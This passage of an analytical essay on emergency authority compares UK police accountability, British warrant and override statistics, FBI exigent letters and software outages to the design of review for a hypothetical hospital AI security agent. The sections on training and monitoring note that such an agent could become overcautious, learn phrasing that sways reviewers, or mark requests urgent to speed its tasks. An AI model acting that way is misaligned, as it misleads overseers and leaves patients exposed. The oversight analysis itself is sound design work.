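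The IOPC, which had argued for keeping the civil test, then had to decide what to do about older cases. Its *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) reasons that it would be unfair to dismiss officers for conduct that would no longer count as misconduct if they repeated it. It therefore tells investigators to withdraw such proceedings in all but exceptional cases. The IOPC dropped the case against Blake in August 2026, after a process of nearly four years, as the Workers Revolutionary Party's *No Action Against The Police Over The Chris Kaba Killing* (2026) reports.

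Parliament also changed how investigations work. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the IOPC may now refer a case to prosecutors before finishing its own report, which should save time. The Act also raises the threshold for referring a case, and gives complainants a statutory right to have a different IOPC official reconsider a decision not to refer. Firearms officers facing criminal proceedings will have anonymity until conviction, though DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, another law firm's summary, lists this among the provisions that needed further steps to come into force.

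Bereaved families and their supporters object to this direction. In Hickman & Rose's *INQUEST responds to Home Office proposals which further undermine police accountability* (2025), Deborah Coles, director of the charity INQUEST, said the measures would increase "impunity and injustice". Lenient review can reduce public trust in an institution, and trust in the IOPC was already low. According to the government's factsheet, confidence in it had fallen from 44% in January 2020 to 35% in 2023.

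It is hard to say how much justified action the old system deterred. The protest shows that officers may refuse armed duty if they think the rules are unfair, which is a real problem. But neither the protest nor low morale measures how often officers on duty held back when force was necessary. The campaign group StopWatch UK (2026) reports in its newsletter, *August 2026*, that the Home Office began a wider review of police accountability on 30 July to make the system faster and simpler.

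Delay is the easier problem for the hospital. A duty manager should not have to wait months to learn whether they will lose their job over a decision made at three in the morning. Finishing the review quickly takes some staff time but does not harm patients, as long as the reviewer has the full log.

Severity involves a trade-off, but the hospital can reduce it by using one standard to judge the disconnection and another to discipline the person responsible. Whether a disconnection met the emergency test should remain an objective question, because an honest mistake harms the wards as much as a careless one. Discipline can be limited to people who lied, ignored a known duty or took a risk they knew to be unacceptable. A manager who made an honest but unreasonable mistake might need retraining or a break from the rota, but not dismissal.

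This arrangement would not satisfy everyone, since a patient's family may want more than a revised checklist, but it doesn't depend on punishment to produce learning. *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025) says the common view that findings of misconduct or unlawful killing lead to better accountability and training rests on a "fundamental misunderstanding". If Godwin and Fulford are right, the hospital has to organise its learning separately in any case.

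### Review outcomes as training data

An agent has no career to lose, so the hospital can always judge its actions by the objective test. But review can still make the agent's next version too cautious if the developer uses the findings to train it. In one common kind of training, the developer scores a model's actions and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring actions more often.

Suppose a correct disconnection scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and leaving the server connected scores nothing. If p is the chance that the disconnection is wrong, acting has a positive average score only when

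p < 1/(1+k)

Setting k at 4, the ratio of harms in the hospital's figures, teaches the agent to act when p is below 20%, which matches the earlier break-even point. If reviewers are upset by a false alarm and double the penalty, the threshold drops to about 11%, and the agent will ignore some intrusions it should have stopped. If they penalise wrong disconnections and give no credit for correct ones, the agent can never gain by acting, so training would teach it to leave the server connected whatever happened.

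Reviewers can cause this accidentally, because usually only actions generate files. The hospital should therefore also review cases in which the agent held back, such as an alarm that met four of the five conditions, or an intrusion that staff discovered the next day. Some of these cases will show that the agent or the emergency test was too cautious.

The score should come from the finding the reviewer made before seeing the outcome. Over thousands of simulated intrusions, good and bad luck would roughly cancel out, so a developer could reasonably score by results. But real disconnections may happen only three times a year. If one is an unlucky false alarm, scoring by results would mark a sound decision as wrong in a third of the real examples the agent learns from.

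Training on reviewers' approval also risks the opposite problem, teaching the agent to look right instead of being right. For example, it might learn which phrases in a justification reviewers find convincing. Basing the score on the host program's log instead of the agent's own account removes the most obvious opportunity to do this. The hospital should also keep some reviewed cases out of the training data to test whether the new version makes better decisions on unseen cases.

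When a police investigation is slow, the officer suffers from the wait and the force may lose their services. Slow review of a faulty AI agent creates a different problem, because the agent stays in use at every hospital that has it and may repeat the fault within hours. Managers should be ready to narrow the agent's authority on a provisional finding, and restore it if the full review clears the agent.

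Reviewers can also overreact. Suppose that one disconnection in 20 is a false alarm even when everything works as planned. If the first false alarm permanently ended an agent's authority, a properly working agent would have a 64% chance of losing it within 20 uses. A short pause while someone checks for a fault is much easier to justify.

### How many uses to review

Reviewing every urgent action takes time, so a hospital may prefer to examine a sample. Whether a sample is enough depends mostly on how many urgent actions there are.

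If a proportion m of uses is misgraded, the chance that n randomly chosen reviews include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If m, the share of cases that are misgraded, is 5%, reviewing 59 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one misgraded case. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every misgraded case. If reviewers catch only 70% of them, the hospital needs 85 reviews for the same chance.

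Suppose the agents across the hospital group use provisional authority 40 times a month, for all kinds of action, and reviewers examine eight of those cases. The formula gives a 34% chance that the sample includes a misgraded case. If exactly two of the 40 are misgraded, the chance is slightly higher, at 36%, because each sound case a reviewer draws leaves fewer sound ones to draw. The sample will probably miss the problem that month. Reaching 59 reviews would take more than seven months, and by then the agent's model may have changed.

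Finding no faults in a sample of that size is also weak reassurance. If 11 of the 40 uses were misgraded, eight random reviews would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. So a manager who reports "eight reviewed, no faults" can't rule out that more than a quarter of the month's uses were not real emergencies.

The hospital should therefore review all 40 actions. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 20 hours a month, which seems modest for actions that no person approved in advance. Reviewers who catch 70% of misgraded cases would have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the two.

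Sampling makes more sense for frequent, minor actions under standing authority. If the agents isolate 600 workstations a month, reviewing 59 at random covers about a tenth of them and still gives the 95% chance. The host program should draw the sample after the actions, so that nobody can know in advance which ones a reviewer will read. Reviewers can add any cases that look odd, such as three isolations on one ward in an hour, but they should count these separately because including them in the sample would make misgrading look more common than it is.

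## Keeping the emergency route from becoming the routine one

Reviewers who look at urgent actions one at a time can miss a gradual rise in the urgent share, the proportion of all requests or actions that people and agents send by the urgent route. Each request may look reasonable by itself while the share climbs for years. Real emergencies then compete with false ones, and ordinary requests wait longer.

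### Priority 2 requests in Britain

In Britain's system for approving access to communications data, police officers and other applicants grade the priority of their own requests. Staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, who decide the requests, aim to answer Priority 2 requests, meant for urgent operational needs, within six working hours. They aim to answer Priority 3 requests by the end of the next working day and Priority 4 requests by the end of the sixth working day.

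Priority 2 is expedited approval, because applicants get no data until someone has approved the request. An applicant who exaggerates the urgency therefore still has to be approved, but is reviewed ahead of other people.

The Priority 2 share more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. This strained the office's staff and delayed routine requests. Inspectors found that some public authorities were misusing the grades, in some cases in breach of the official code of practice. The office took this up with the authorities and the National Police Chiefs' Council, and by November the share had fallen to 18%. The monthly figures for 2024 suggest where the regraded requests went:

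| Month | Authorisations | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | Priority 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 25,787 | 23.1% | 27.2% | 49.7% |
| April | 24,996 | 25.1% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| August | 23,398 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 49.4% |
| November | 26,302 | 17.7% | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| December | 23,133 | 17.7% | 30.7% | 51.6% |

Between April and November, Priority 2's share of cases fell by 7.4 percentage points, while Priority 3, the next-day grade, gained 4.6 and Priority 4 gained 2.9. At April's share, November would have had about 1,950 more Priority 2 cases. By December, though, Priority 4 had gained more than Priority 3. The mix of cases was changing, and nobody tracked individual requests from one grade to another. But the total number of cases was higher in November than in April, so the office didn't get this result by discouraging requests in general.

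Many of the applicants who had claimed urgency apparently needed an answer the next day rather than the same day. A system with only "urgent" and "six days" would have given them no honest way to ask for that. The problem remained at the end of the year. If the share more than doubled to reach 25%, it must have been below 12.5% in 2019.

### How a queue rewards exaggeration

A simple model shows why the urgent share can keep growing once it starts. Suppose requests arrive at random and a single reviewer spends ten minutes on each, on average, and is busy 90% of the time. Urgent requests go first, but the reviewer finishes the current review before starting another. If u is the share of requests that carry an urgent label, and review times follow the exponential distribution commonly used for such queues, the average waits before a review starts are

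urgent: 9 / (1 − 0.9u) minutes

ordinary: 90 / (1 − 0.9u) minutes

The 9 is a new request's expected wait, in minutes, for the current review to finish, which is ten minutes multiplied by the 90% chance that a review is under way. The divisor shrinks as the number of urgent requests at the front of the queue grows.

| Urgent share | Urgent wait | Ordinary wait | Time saved by the urgent label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
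| 10% | 10 minutes | 99 minutes | 89 minutes |
| 25% | 12 minutes | 116 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 164 minutes | 147 minutes |

The average wait over all requests is 90 minutes in every row, so labelling only changes who waits longer. When more people exaggerate, waits grow within each grade, and they grow most for people who grade honestly. Those people also have more reason to start exaggerating, because an urgent label would now save them nearly an hour more than it did when only one request in ten was marked urgent.

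The model can't predict the British office's waiting times, because the office has many staff and several grades, but it fits the delay to routine requests that the office reported. The office has also warned that further funding cuts could force it to lengthen its target times. The model suggests that if the ordinary targets lengthened most, applicants would have more reason to choose Priority 2.

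AI agents could learn to exaggerate urgency without anyone intending it. If a developer rewards an agent in training for finishing tasks quickly, and requests marked urgent get faster answers, the agent may learn to mark requests urgent whether or not they are.

Even a ten-minute wait is too long for the prescribing server, because on the earlier figures review stopped being worthwhile after about 6.4 minutes. A call about disconnecting the server should therefore interrupt whatever the duty manager is reviewing. In the same model, interruption cuts the average urgent wait to about one minute when a tenth of requests are urgent. When half are urgent, the average rises to eight minutes even with interruption, because urgent requests mostly wait behind other urgent requests.

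### Urgent warrants

Priority 2 shortens the wait for approval, but an urgent British warrant lets the authorities act before a judge has decided. In 2024, 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (8.6%) and 565 of 3,028 equipment interference warrants (18.7%) were urgent. Only 7 of law enforcement agencies' 1,187 authorisations to use informants were urgent.

These differences don't show that anyone misused the urgent procedure. The chance to get into a suspect's phone may last only a few hours, whereas recruiting an informant probably takes long enough for ordinary approval. Because no single urgent share is normal for every kind of action, an organisation needs a separate baseline for each.

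Interception warrants seem to allow a comparison over time. The *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* (2016), from IOCCO, which then oversaw interception, records about 80 urgent warrants among the 3,059 issued in 2015, or 2.6%. It describes these as exceptionally urgent cases, such as a credible threat to life within 24 hours or the imminent delivery of a large quantity of drugs.

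The share has more than tripled since then, but the meaning of "urgent" changed when the Investigatory Powers Act brought judges into the process. In 2015 warrants did not need a judge's approval, and an urgent warrant was one that the minister had approved but a senior official had signed. Now it is one that takes effect before a judge approves it. If the minister can sign tonight but no judge can decide until morning, the warrant is urgent under the current definition but would have been ordinary in 2015. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show whether officials have become more willing to claim an emergency.

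### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals have long faced a version of the same problem. Their software limits which records each member of staff can open, but patients move between departments and fall ill unexpectedly, so many systems let staff override the limits. This is usually called "break-the-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the standard safeguards: the clinician must give a reason, the software logs the access and someone reviews it later.

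Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of one hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Each of the three safeguards existed in some form, but the log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were preset phrases or were of no use to an auditor. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that in Norway, staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so.

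Little seems to have changed in the eight years after Rostad and Edsberg's study. For the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) questioned users and administrators over several rounds and drew reports from a hospital trust's record system. Staff still used overrides extensively, and nobody systematically followed up the long override logs.

Most of this was probably honest. Hystad concluded that staff needed the overrides to keep patients safe, because the ordinary access rules didn't match the way treatment worked. Banning overrides would have made care worse. The suggested improvements included more training, access rules that follow the course of treatment, and overrides that are easier to use. Easier overrides would help in a real emergency but might well increase routine use.

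A high override rate is also easier to defend for reading records than for disconnecting a server. Opening the wrong record invades a patient's privacy, while refusing access to the right one may kill the patient, so hospitals reasonably allow access when in doubt. With the prescribing server, people can be injured whether the agent disconnects it unnecessarily or leaves it running when it should be disconnected.

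Rostad and Edsberg also found that the log entries in which staff gave informative reasons were a starting point for redesigning ordinary access so that people would not need the override. The host program's log of the five emergency conditions would give the hospital much better data for this.

### The FBI's exigent letters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a phone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office to supply call records connected with the hijackers. At first the FBI gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas. Later it began issuing "exigent letters", which asked for records immediately and promised that subpoenas would follow. In 2003, staff who helped set up a new unit at headquarters brought the practice with them.

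Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that the unit issued at least 722 letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Some of the letters helped the FBI assess very serious terrorist threats. But many were issued when there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had sought the subpoena that the letter mentioned.

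No supervisor or lawyer had to review the letters. Phone company employees working in the unit's offices sometimes drafted them for FBI staff to sign. When investigators asked why they had signed, some staff said they had inherited the practice, and others thought someone else had approved it. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and did not stop their use.

The letters resembled provisional authority, since the FBI acted first and promised proper authorisation later. But when the authorisation failed to arrive, the FBI faced no consequences and kept the records, and a backlog of requests without legal process built up. In 2006, after the Inspector General's office started asking questions, the FBI issued the first of 11 "blanket" letters to cover past requests, some more than three years old. The law did not allow such retroactive authorisation, and none of the blanket letters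 mentioned that the FBI already had the records.

With an expiry rule, the FBI's software would have locked each set of records after a week without a subpoena, and agents would have noticed within the first month that the subpoenas weren't coming. Instead, the practice lasted until the Inspector General's first report in March 2007. The FBI then ended the letters, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It eventually deleted records relating to nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

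### Fast releases at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Software companies also have slow and fast routes for making changes, and two large failures began on the fast one. In both cases, the company used the fast route for a whole category of changes, whether or not each one was urgent.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company put new versions of the software through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company skipped the staged release for new detection rules, which it called "Rapid Response Content", to keep up with attackers.

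On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released two new rules of this kind. One made the program try to read a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but by then the damage was worldwide. An error in the automatic checker had let the faulty rule through. The company had also relied on a stress test from March and the success of earlier rules of the same type.

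The rules were part of regular operations and were meant to collect data about possible new attack techniques, which hardly seems to require releasing them to every customer at once. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) accepted that each new rule should go out in stages. The company now releases a rule to successively larger groups, waits and collects data after each step, and withdraws the rule if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to receive it.

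The failure that Cloudflare (2025) described on 5 December 2025 is an even clearer example. The company was gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. The command triggered an old bug, and sites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors for about 25 minutes.

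The engineers used the careful route for the urgent change and the instant one for housekeeping that had no effect on customers. They followed an established procedure and had used the same switch safely before, though never on this type of rule. A similar instant change had caused a longer outage in November, and the company had not finished the repairs it planned afterwards.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". By spring 2026, Cloudflare had made gradual release with automatic reversal the default for configuration changes that affect customers' traffic. The hospital should treat updates to its security agent the same way. A new detection rule can start on one ward's machines, and only an attack already in progress should justify sending it everywhere at once.

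### Comparing the remedies

These cases have different causes, so they need different remedies. British applicants exaggerated to get faster answers, Norwegian hospital staff had no workable ordinary route, the FBI faced no consequence for missing paperwork, and the software companies assigned whole categories of work to the fast route.

In the queue model, reducing the reviewer's workload shortens ordinary waits more than correcting the labels does. Suppose half of all requests are labelled urgent. If the hospital corrects enough labels to bring that share down to 10%, ordinary waits fall from 164 minutes to 99. If it instead removes one request in nine, so that the reviewer is busy 80% of the time rather than 90%, ordinary waits fall to 67 minutes and urgent waits fall from 16 minutes to 13. A faster ordinary route gives requesters less reason to exaggerate urgency, provided that review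 stays as careful as before. An intermediate grade, like Britain's next-day one, helps for the same reason.

Turning a recurring emergency into standing authority removes the need for repeated requests. Suppose the agent keeps asking at night for urgent permission to block one type of infected laptop. The doctors, pharmacists and engineers who approve its plans can review the whole class by day, limit the number of blocks and let the agent act without asking. They should examine the class as if it were new, because ten urgent uses without a fault rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault rate above about 26%. CrowdStrike had also trusted a short run of successes. The FBI used a corrupt version of this remedy when it tried to legitimise old requests with blanket letters, without examining them. The agent should never get standing authority to disconnect the prescribing server, because that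 action is too harmful and too rare for a good record to build up.

Outside grading, in which someone other than the applicant decides what is urgent, would have dealt directly with Britain's problem, but it can make ordinary requests wait much longer. If grading adds one minute to each ten-minute review, a reviewer who was busy 90% of the time becomes busy 99% of the time, and in the model the ordinary wait rises from 99 minutes to more than 18 hours. Software should therefore do the first grading by fixed rules, as the host program already does for the emergency test, and people can check a sample of the results. A team that repeatedly exaggerates urgency could lose the right to mark its own requests as urgent, which seems better than delaying a request that may affect a patient.

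Expiry works well against the FBI's problem but hardly helps with Britain's, because a Priority 2 applicant already has proper approval, leaving nothing to ratify.

### How a hard cap can block a real emergency

The simplest remedy is a budget, such as a maximum number of urgent actions a year. A budget makes people think before they use the urgent route. But if software enforces the budget as a hard cap, the software will eventually refuse a justified action.

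Suppose the hospital can expect three justified disconnections of the prescribing server a year, arising at random. A cap of four a year would then block at least one of them in nearly one year in five, even if the agent never made a mistake. On the earlier figures, with one alarm in 20 false, each blocked disconnection would cost £75,000 on average. The real loss could be larger because attacks often come in clusters, so the fifth emergency may well arrive in the same week as the fourth, when staff are already exhausted.

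Strict controls can also hinder repairs. During its two outages, Cloudflare found that its own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and some of the systems that grant access had also failed. Cloudflare has since built backup access routes to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. These changes widen emergency access rather than cap it, which makes monitoring it more important.

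The hospital should therefore use its budget to decide when to investigate. After the fourth disconnection in a year, the host program could alert the on-call director, and the hospital could put a security engineer on every night shift until managers understand the cause. The agent would still have the authority to disconnect in a fifth emergency, but would be less likely to need it.

This objection doesn't apply to the caps on isolating workstations, which limit the damage that one fault can do. The rule that suspends the agent's emergency authority when a review is a month overdue is harder to defend, because it can also stop the agent from responding to a real emergency. It is acceptable only if reviewers get a warning well before the deadline and an engineer covers the nights while the authority is suspended.

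### Alarm levels for the hospital's agent

Suppose the 40 monthly uses of provisional authority assumed earlier are among 400 cases that need a person's decision before or after the action, making the urgent share 10%. The hospital should leave the 600 monthly workstation isolations out of the calculation, because including them would reduce the share to 4% and make any rise harder to see.

The number of urgent cases each month will vary by chance, so it is reasonable to set a first alarm at more than 52 and a second at more than 60. If the true share of urgent cases stays at 10%, the count will exceed 52 in about 2% of months and 60 in fewer than one month in a thousand. If the true share rises to 15%, the first alarm will go off in about 85% of months.

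The hospital should compare each month's share with a fixed baseline, agreed when it grants the authority. A share that doubles over five years grows by just over 1% a month, and a manager who compares each month with the last would be unlikely to notice. Managers should change the baseline only after a review, and should record the reason.

| Measure | Usual level | Alarm | First response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
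| Uses of provisional authority in a month | 40 | More than 52 | Look for a real wave of attacks, unanswered calls or a slow ordinary queue |
| The same measure | 40 | More than 60 | The on-call director decides within a day whether to narrow the authority or add staff |
| Misgraded uses found in a month | 1 or 2 | 5 or more | Correct the emergency test or the agent |
| Disconnections of the prescribing server in a quarter | 0 or 1 | 3 | Review the whole plan, including who is on call |
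| Average wait for ordinary approval | 99 minutes | More than two hours for a week | Add a reviewer or remove needless requests |
| Actions in the network's own logs with no recorded permission | 0 | 1 | Withdraw the credential and investigate |

Waiting times on the ordinary route may give the earliest warning that the emergency route is becoming routine, because a slow queue gives people a reason to exaggerate urgency before the share of urgent requests rises. An increase in the use of provisional authority may also come from a gap in the night rota rather than from the agent.

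The last row guards against people avoiding the count. Alongside its exigent letters, the FBI unit asked for records by email, by phone and on Post-it notes. Fine reported that these informal requests covered at least 3,500 phone numbers, more than the letters did, and that poor record-keeping hid their full extent. If the hospital counted only the urgent requests that reached its host program, an engineer who gave the agent an administrator's password to save time would make the urgent share look lower than it was.
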